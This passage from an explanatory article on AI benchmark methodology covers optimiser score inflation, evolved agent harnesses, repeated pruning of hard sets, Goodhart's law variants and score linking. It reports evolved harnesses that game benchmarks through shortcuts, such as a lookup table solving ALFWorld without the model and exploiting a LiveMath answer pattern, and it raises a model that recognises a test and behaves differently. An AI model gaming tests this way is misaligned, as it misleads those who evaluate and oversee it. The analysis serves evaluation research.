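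The McNemar test at the 5 percent level accepted three rewrites in 32 runs, none of them harmful. Simple acceptance accepted 69, of which 19 lowered the held-out score. But the McNemar test also rejected most of the rewrites that helped, so on TREC the loops that used it gained 7 points less with the smaller model and 12 points less with the larger one.

When Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh questions, the calibrated threshold gained 0.28 points per decision, while simple acceptance lost 0.47. This advantage disappeared over whole runs, possibly because lock-in had already made simple acceptance stricter.

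These loops started from one-sentence instructions, such as "Classify the question." That starting point favours accepting almost any early rewrite, at least on TREC, where first rewrites usually helped. A team whose instruction is already well tuned has less to gain and more to lose. Hu and Tang approximated this case by restarting a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an instruction that one of its own earlier runs had produced. Over eight runs with 16 questions, the reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but held-out scores changed by only −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and held-out scores rose by 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after seeing the results of the first half, and they did not try the stricter rules from this starting point.

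### GEPA and MIPROv2

Widely used prompt optimisers show the same inflation. GEPA repeatedly rewrites an instruction based on failures on training questions, and returns the version that scores best on a reused validation set. MIPROv2 first writes a fixed list of instructions, then searches for the best one on the validation set. Both use the validation set as the selection set. Hu and Tang ran each optimiser five times per setting, with Qwen3.5-4B answering the questions and a larger model writing the instructions.

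| Optimiser and starting point | Task | Reported gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain | Reported gain, 256 questions | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, its own best program | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, its own best program | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
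| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

These results mean that a user who judges progress by the optimiser's own validation score may be badly misled. When GEPA started from a good program, its validation score rose by 25 points on both tasks with 16 questions, but the actual gain was less than 5 points. The results do not cast doubt on the published gains, which GEPA's developers measured on separate test sets.

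A larger validation set made GEPA's reported scores more accurate without making its programs detectably better. The number of evaluations was fixed, so from the one-sentence start GEPA could examine about 91 programs with 16 questions but only 9 with 256. With the smaller set, the wider search seems to have made up for the less accurate measurement. MIPROv2 chose from almost the same list of instructions with either set, and the larger set nearly doubled its real gain on TREC.

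### An audit of 64 questions

A correction that needs far fewer evaluations is to keep the selection set small and measure the result separately. On 64 questions not used in selection, Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the one in use after 19 generations. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 questions needs to score its candidates.

Across 151 runs with 16 questions, the loops overstated their gains by an average of 10.8 points, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. The audit removed the bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points. Doubling the audit to 128 questions reduced it to 4.4 points.

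An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points in those runs. The audit can therefore detect a false gain of 25 points but can't confirm a real gain of 3. Hu and Tang estimate that confirming a 3-point gain would take a few hundred questions. Confirming a gain is even harder on the example hard set. If two equal systems each made one attempt at 64 such problems, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 3.6 points, while each system's true score would be only 4.8 percent.

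Hu and Tang also tried a correction that needs no extra questions. They shrank each accepted gain according to how much the candidates' scores seemed to vary by luck. This nearly removed the average bias, but the typical error was still 10.7 points. Shrinkage can't correct for luck that all candidates share, such as an unusually easy set of questions.

### Evolved harnesses on Terminal-Bench

Hu and Tang studied only instructions for short tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested loops that rewrite an agent's whole harness. They split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for search, 10 for choosing among the resulting harnesses and 34 for the final test. They ran three models, each with the original harness and with the best evolved one.

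| Model | Original harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

Wang, Zhu and colleagues found no detectable gain from harness evolution, but their evidence does not support their stronger conclusion that it overfits severely. Each score averages two runs on 34 tasks, so a single attempt changes it by about 1.5 points. If two runs of the same system disagree on a fifth of the tasks, the average difference across the three models has a standard error of about 3 points, and a real improvement of 5 points could easily have gone undetected. Choosing among harnesses on ten tasks also depends largely on luck.

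Evolution also improved scores on the search tasks only slightly, so there was little gain to lose. When all 89 tasks were used for both search and evaluation, it raised the average single-attempt score from 67.6 to 69.7 percent. This gain is much smaller than those reported for Hu and Tang's loops, perhaps because the search lasted only five rounds.

The comparison with repeated attempts is more informative. The original harness solved 82.0 percent of the tasks when it had five tries at each and a task counted as solved if any try passed its tests. Five tries spread across the successive evolved harnesses solved 79.0 percent. Much of the apparent progress in such a loop may therefore come from having more tries.

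The result was different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games. Letting the agent revise its harness while it played raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5. But the agent adapted the harness to each game and was scored on that same game, so the experiment does not test whether the changes would help elsewhere.

### Shortcuts that survive a held-out test

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined what evolved harnesses had learned. It covered 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution method. Of these, 21 showed a significant gain on the search tasks, and the paper divided each of those gains into three parts.

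1. They gave the original harness as much computing as the evolved one used. Any improvement counts as the effect of extra computing.
2. An AI agent, with a human reviewer, looked for shortcuts specific to the benchmark and disabled them in the evolved harness. The resulting drop counts as overfitting.
3. The rest of the gain is an upper limit on general improvement.

On average, overfitting accounted for 54 percent of the gain and extra computing for 14 percent. The benchmarks differed greatly, as averages of their individual results show.

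| Benchmark | Settings | Overfitting | Extra computing | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The average share of overfitting would be about 3 percent without ALFWorld and LiveMath, so the 54 percent figure mostly reflects how easy those two benchmarks are to exploit. In LiveMath, 21 of the 35 search questions included an option stating that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. That option was right all 21 times, and all three evolution methods found the pattern. On ALFWorld, one evolved harness was a 503-line program with a table of where household objects are usually found. It solved every search task without calling the language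 model.

Held-out questions from the same source can share the same shortcut. One evolved LiveMath harness correctly answered all 53 test questions that contained the special option, but only 22 of the other 71. Without this breakdown, its overall test score of 60 percent would look like evidence of better mathematics.

Ding and colleagues count only the shortcuts they could find and disable, so their analysis treats a gain from the winner's curse as possible general improvement. For example, on SWE-bench Verified, the evolved harnesses for two models gained 8.3 and 12.5 points on the search tasks, and the analysis put both gains entirely in that category. Both harnesses then did worse than the original on held-out tasks, a pattern that selection luck would produce.

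Ding and colleagues selected among the harnesses from one evolution method using scores on separate validation tasks instead of the search tasks. This raised the average held-out score on SWE-bench Verified by 8.5 points, although the analysis had found few shortcuts there. On LiveMath, where the validation questions contained the same shortcut as the search questions, it raised the score by only 0.8 points.

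## How repeated pruning changes what counts as progress

A team that reuses one hard set for many decisions ends up with inflated scores, so it may want a new set after each promotion. The easiest way to get one is to prune again with the newly promoted system as the baseline. This gives the next candidates room to improve but changes the test, so after a few rounds a rise in the score may no longer mean what it did at the start. This is known as drift.

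### Three rounds on the example pool

Suppose a team screens the example pool with eight attempts, which leaves 187 problems, 157 of them valid and 30 with wrong answer keys. The team promotes a system that reliably solves 100 of the valid problems, removes those 100, and uses the remaining 87 as the next hard set. It then runs two more rounds. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every promoted system also solves the problems removed in earlier rounds.

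| Round | Problems in the hard set | Share with wrong keys | Solved by the promoted system | Its hard-set score | Its full-pool score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 187 | 16% | 100 | 53% | 91.3% |
| 2 | 87 | 34% | 30 | 34% | 94.3% |
| 3 | 57 | 53% | 15 | 26% | 95.8% |
| 4 | 42 | 71% | | | |

Each system is better than the one before, but the hard-set scores fall by half. Plotting the scores on one chart would make the systems look like they were getting worse. The opposite mistake is to report each score as a gain over the old incumbent's recorded zero. Those gains add up to well over 100 points, even though they come from solving 145 problems out of 1,000.

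It is optimistic to assume that a candidate loses no problems outside the hard set. Suppose the first candidate gains 40 problems in the 187-problem hard set and loses 60 of the 813 outside it. Its score falls by 2 points on the full pool, but the team sees only the hard-set score, which rises by 21 points.

This gets worse in later rounds because the unchecked part of the pool keeps growing. By round 4 it contains 958 problems, while the hard set has only 12 valid problems left to solve. A candidate could solve all 12, start failing 13 of the unchecked problems, and still be promoted with the best score of its round.

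Running each new baseline on the full pool would bring lost problems back into the hard set, since the new baseline fails them. But it can also make a team alternate between two models without improving its score on the pool. In the earlier algebra and geometry example, models A and B both score 70 percent on the pool, and each leads by 27 points on the other's failures. A team that starts with A will promote B, then promote A again after building a new hard set from B's failures. It could continue indefinitely, recording a 27-point gain each time.

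All 30 problems with wrong answer keys stay in the set through every round, and an audit at the start only delays their effect. If reviewers catch 24 of them, the other six still make up a third of the hard set by round 4.

A team can instead review disputed answers in every round. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of factual claims from long AI-written research reports and lets systems challenge its answer key. A system that disagrees with the key must submit evidence. An auditor compares this evidence with the reasons on file and corrects the key if the system has the better case. The system is scored only after this review, and its score applies to that numbered version of the benchmark.

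Huang and colleagues tested the method by hiding claims with known answers among those they gave to PhD-level specialists. Working alone, the specialists labelled 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly. After four rounds of auditing proposals from increasingly capable systems, they labelled 90.9 percent correctly. Some of this gain presumably came from the systems' own research. The method also needs an auditor for every disagreement, and an auditor who accepts persuasive but wrong arguments will gradually shift the answer key towards the models' answers.

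### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked of monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with that wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

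A hard-set score is a proxy for how well a system works in use, which is what the team wants to improve. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that selecting on a proxy can go wrong.

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for lucky noise. Both selection steps in the cycle produce this effect, the screen through regression to the mean and the promotion through the winner's curse. This variant has the best direct evidence, from the untrained model that appeared to improve in Xu and colleagues' experiments and from the inflated scores in Hu and Tang's loops. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, since Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Hu and Tang's threshold based on past proposals is one such correction.

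Noise alone need not make selection harmful, because in Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model the high scorers are still better than average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often there are very large differences between the measure and the goal. If they are common enough, raising the measure can become useless for the goal or even harm it. Luck on a pass/fail test rarely produces such large differences, but a shortcut that answers dozens of questions at once can, so shortcuts are probably the greater danger in a pruning cycle.

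The extremal variant occurs when selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between measure and goal breaks down. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Repeated pruning could cause a similar breakdown on a hard set. In round 4 of the example, only 12 of the 42 problems are valid, so a model can score above 29 percent only by matching some wrong answer keys. Above that level, a higher score is a sign of memorisation or shared mistakes. GPT-5.2's success on SWE-bench tasks that looked almost impossible suggests that this can happen on a fixed test. There is no direct evidence from a test pruned over several rounds.

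In the causal variant, someone acts on the score in a way that breaks its link to the goal. For example, if a teacher drills students in general test-taking skills, their scores on one test become a poorer guide to their scores on another. The equivalent in the cycle is editing a system after reading its failures, between scoring one candidate and proposing the next. The shortcuts that Ding and colleagues found in evolved harnesses are clear cases, though they come from ordinary task suites rather than hard sets.

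The causal variant is hard to tell apart from luck. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models trained to score other models' answers, describes as an example a scoring model that rates long answers higher because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting on its scores produces longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, this should look much like the regressional variant in its data, so a gap between selection and held-out scores doesn't show which of the two caused it.

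The adversarial variant needs a second party with its own goals. This could be an outside developer who trains for a public hard set, or a candidate system that recognises the test and behaves differently on it. There is no direct evidence that either happens in a repeated pruning cycle. The reward-model study was not expected to capture this variant because its models were too weak to manipulate anything.

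In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) list 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users, including by letting developers run it as often as they like. The researchers rate this problem 0.8 out of 1 for severity and estimate that restricting on-demand runs makes it 70 percent less likely. Both figures are expert judgements, not measurements. An automated loop could hardly adopt the restriction, since it runs the same problems every round.

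*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* disputes the four-way division, objecting that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful and that the regressional one doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair here, because a lucky score can mislead a team in the first round, before any pressure has built up.

### A theory of collecting each model's errors

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied mathematically whether collecting each new model's errors keeps leading to better models. The basic process they analyzed resembles Dynabench.

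1. Developers train a classifier on the current dataset. It may still get a share ε of that dataset wrong.
2. Annotators find the cases that this classifier gets wrong in the whole population of interest.
3. The next dataset mixes the original data and the errors from every round so far, in equal parts.

After the last round, all the classifiers vote on each case.

If training were perfect (ε = 0), three rounds would be enough to remove all errors. No classifier would repeat an earlier one's mistake, so at most one of the three could be wrong about any case, and the other two would outvote it.

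With imperfect training, three rounds reduce the error from about ε to the order of ε². This rough calculation assumes that the original data match the population. The first classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of cases. Those errors make up half of the second dataset, on which the second classifier may be wrong up to ε of the time. The second classifier therefore gets at most a share 2ε of those errors wrong too, so both are wrong on at most 2ε² of all cases. Similar calculations for the other two pairs give limits of 3ε² and 6ε². The vote fails only when at least two classifiers are wrong on the same case, so its error is at most 11ε². If ε is 1 percent, the error falls from 1 percent to 0.11 percent or less.

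The negative result holds for three or more rounds. Shirali and colleagues construct cases in which the error never falls below ε²/8, however the organisers mix the data or weight the votes. This happens because the allowance ε applies to the whole dataset, and each new round makes every older group of errors a smaller part of it. A classifier can then get more of an old group wrong and still stay within its allowance.

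The theorem shows only that, in the worst case, nobody can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than ε². This is weaker than showing that three rounds are enough. With ε at 1 percent, the rough calculation guarantees an error below about 1 in 900 after three rounds, while the lower limit is 1 in 80,000, so later rounds could still reduce the error a great deal within that range.

To see how often bad cases arise in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI, using small models. They kept only examples that one fixed model had already classified correctly, so an error of zero was possible. No simulation reached zero error, however many rounds it ran. On CIFAR-10, runs that began badly tended to stay bad.

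Wrong labels make the theoretical result worse. If more than a fraction ε of the population has random labels, no classifier can learn those labels, so these cases keep turning up among the errors. Shirali and colleagues prove that they soon make up a substantial part of the dataset, much as the 30 wrong keys do in the example pool.

The theory covers only questions with two possible answers. It assumes that annotators find every kind of error in proportion to how common it is, that developers always reach the same ε, and that data is unlimited. Real benchmarks are unlikely to meet such favorable conditions, which makes the negative results more worrying and the positive ones less useful as a guide.

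The process trains models on its datasets, whereas a pruning team uses the hard set mainly as a test. It also keeps the original data in the mixture and ends with a vote among all the models, while a pruning team discards the solved problems and keeps only the latest system. The guaranteed benefit of the first three rounds depends on the old data and the vote, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to pruning, which removes both.

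Shirali and colleagues also propose a hierarchical design. It runs the three-round process, treats the vote of the resulting classifiers as a single model, and collects that model's errors. It repeats this twice, each time starting from a mixture that includes the errors collected so far. The three combined models then vote. The error falls to the order of ε³. If ε is 1 percent, that is roughly one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, ignoring constant factors. But the design requires nine sequential rounds of data collection, and Shirali and colleagues say that adding more levels may be impractical.

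### The case for renewing a test

Keeping the same test doesn't solve the problem either, because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) collected mostly self-reported scores up to March 2026. The five best coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, but 9.1 points apart on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. A team that relied on SWE-bench Verified alone would have missed most of the difference between them.

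A test can still distinguish between models when most of them score near the maximum. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) examined a red-teaming test on which 67 of 77 models scored above 95 percent. An item response model, which takes into account which questions each model failed as well as how many, still spread those 67 models over a wide range of estimated ability. This is a reason to keep easy questions, but each estimate near the maximum depends on only a handful of failures and could shift considerably if the test were run again.

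By round 4, the incumbent scores 95.8 percent on the example pool and a perfect system would score 97, so a team has reason to want a new test. But pruning only changes the scale, because the 12 valid problems the incumbent still fails are worth 1.2 points on the full pool and 29 on the hard set. The team needs harder problems, which it can add without deleting any old ones.

### Frozen samples, regression sets and weighted samples

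Three methods keep testing models on the original pool by running some of the discarded problems. A frozen sample is a random part of the pool that the team sets aside before the first screen and runs unchanged in every round. A regression set contains problems that an earlier system solved reliably, so failures on it may indicate lost abilities. With weighted sampling, the team runs only a random share of the solved problems and counts each one more heavily.

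The table compares these methods for the candidate that gains 40 problems and loses 60. It assumes that the gains are problems the baseline never solved and the losses are problems it nearly always solved. Each system runs once.

| What the team runs | Problems | Expected change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard set only | 187 | +21 points | 2 |
| Full pool | 1,000 | −2 points | 1.3 |
| Frozen random sample | 100 | −2 points | 5 |
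| Regression set | 100 | −12 points | 4 |
| Hard set plus a weighted sample of the rest | 287 | −2 points | 4 |

**The frozen sample** is the simplest to interpret, because its score always estimates the same quantity. It requires 100 extra runs per system here but is far too small to detect a 2-point fall. Repeating the runs would reduce the standard error only to about 3 points, because the 100 problems are themselves a random sample. The sample also saturates along with the rest of the pool, and it stops being a fair check if a loop uses its scores to choose candidates.

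*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) studies an agent that its developers keep changing. It describes a fixed subset of questions chosen from historical results instead of at random. An item response model of earlier passes and failures helps to pick representative questions. Such a subset could be more precise than a random one of the same size, but only while new versions of the agent fail roughly the same questions as the old ones.

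The regression set detects the loss with the same number of runs, since the fall is three times its standard error. It doesn't measure gains or detect the loss of abilities that its problems don't test. It also needs a new run of the baseline, because if the team chooses problems that the baseline solved in all eight attempts, the unchanged baseline will solve only about 95 percent of them next time. A rule that allowed no failures on 100 such problems would reject an identical copy of the baseline more than 99 percent of the time.

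**Weighted sampling** includes every hard problem, but each of the 100 sampled problems here counts about eight times, so a 2-point fall is again too small to distinguish from noise. Over many rounds, the team should also keep every problem's chance of selection from falling too low. A problem with a 1-in-50 chance of being run would count 50 times when selected and could change the score on a 1,000-problem pool by 5 points.

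Shirali and colleagues' process also reweights examples instead of deleting them, so it keeps some of the original data. But it mixes all rounds equally, so the original data's share falls with each new round, from a half to a third to a quarter. A team that wants a stable measure can keep that share fixed.

### Linking versions with an item response model

Another approach lets the versions differ and estimates how much their difficulties differ. Under the Rasch model introduced earlier, a model's chance of solving a problem depends only on its ability minus the problem's difficulty. Suppose a reference model solves an old problem half the time and a new one a tenth of the time. Under the Rasch model, the new problem is ln(9), or about 2.2 units, harder than the old one. If a later model solves the new problem half the time, its ability is 2.2 units higher than the reference model's. It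 should then solve the old problem 90 percent of the time, which the team can estimate without testing it on that problem.

Wang and colleagues, whose screen keeps problems of medium difficulty, use nine reference models to fix the difficulty of a set of anchor problems. When a new model is too strong for the anchors, they extend the test with generated problems that it solves about half the time, and run the reference models on those problems to place them on the same scale. Every addition therefore requires running all nine reference models. The method probably works less well as the new model pulls further ahead, since the reference models will fail nearly all the new problems and their results will give little information about how hard each one is.

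The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links whole benchmarks instead of single problems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent when C equals D. A computer program finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together. Models tested on several benchmarks provide the links, so the method can compare two models that never took the same test.

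Epoch AI's current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. The scale, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should rise from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. The same progress therefore looks more than twice as large on ARC-AGI, and the index corrects for this.

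Linking takes little work if the scores already exist, but it has several weaknesses when the benchmarks are pruned hard sets. One is that it assumes a single number describes ability, although Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test of locating photographs. Under this assumption, a system that improves on hard problems must also improve on easy ones. If the team ran the candidate that gained 40 problems and lost 60 only on the hard set, it would get a higher ability estimate, and the calculation would not reveal the losses.

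The models used to link a hard set to the pool it came from can also bias that link. In the algebra and geometry example, the hard set built from model A's failures looks harder than the pool based on model A's scores, but easier based on model B's. A team should therefore not rely on the baseline alone for the link.

Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of new, very hard tests, because few models have yet scored well on them. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 percent. The example baseline's 4.8 percent on the 187-problem hard set wouldn't count toward the four.

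Wrong answer keys also affect the scale, because the formula assumes that a strong enough model can approach 100 percent. In round 2 of the example, a perfect system would score only 66 percent, and with ARC-AGI's slope the formula would rate it just 3 ECI points above the difficulty of the test. Ho and colleagues also note that splitting a benchmark in two doubles its influence on the result. A team that entered every pruned version as a separate benchmark would give its original pool more weight each round.

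Few studies have checked how well such links hold. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared two versions of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For the seven systems with both scores, a doubling on the old version corresponded to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, with an uncertainty range from just over 2 to about 2.6. The factor would have been 2 if the new version had only multiplied every score by the same number.

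Costa also compared six systems on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The link between the two looked like a simple shift when he used the same kind of curve as the ECI, but not when he compared the percentages directly. He estimates that detecting a 10 percent error in the slope of such a link would take about 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions. Most teams won't have that many, so a linked score is better for showing large changes over several years than for deciding whether one candidate should replace another.

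A team can link versions of a test with less dependence on individual anchor problems, which are the problems the versions share. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) removes anchors with unreliable estimates, then links successive versions through all the remaining anchors together, so the anchors need to stay stable only as a group. This would not help if pruning had removed nearly all the anchors.

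### Scores with no upper limit

Some tasks avoid the ceiling because there is always a better answer to find. *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) collects 69 mathematical construction problems of this kind. One is to build the largest possible network in which every point has at most four connections and lies within five steps of every other point. GPT-6 Astra, without tools, built a valid network of 203 points. The best published one has 364, so Astra scored 203/364, or 0.56. A network of more than 364 points would score above 1.

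The references stay fixed within each version of the exam. Changing one between versions doesn't make scores incomparable the way pruning does, because anyone who knows the old and new references can convert one score into the other exactly. For another problem in the exam, the reference was once a construction of size 5,041, and a later construction of size 5,286 scored 1.049 against it. The same construction scores 0.986 against the current reference of 5,362.

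A few problems can dominate the average. Only 30 of the 69 references are the best published results. The other 39 are constructions by Zhang's algorithms, and some of these constructions are easy to beat. With code and web access, Astra beat one of them by a factor of nine, and that answer contributed 13 of the 143 points in its overall score. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.43 on those 39 problems with the same tools, with a 95 percent interval from 1.52 to 4.10.

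The meaning of a score also depends on what the system can look up. On the 30 problems with published records, Astra's average rose from 0.76 without tools to 0.998 with them, but it beat none of the records. It may have found many of the published answers online.

The method's main requirement is that a program can measure the quality of a solution, for example by the size of a network or the speed of code. Many coding tasks meet this requirement at least partly, but most legal and customer-service tasks don't. For those, a team still has to choose which old problems to keep running.
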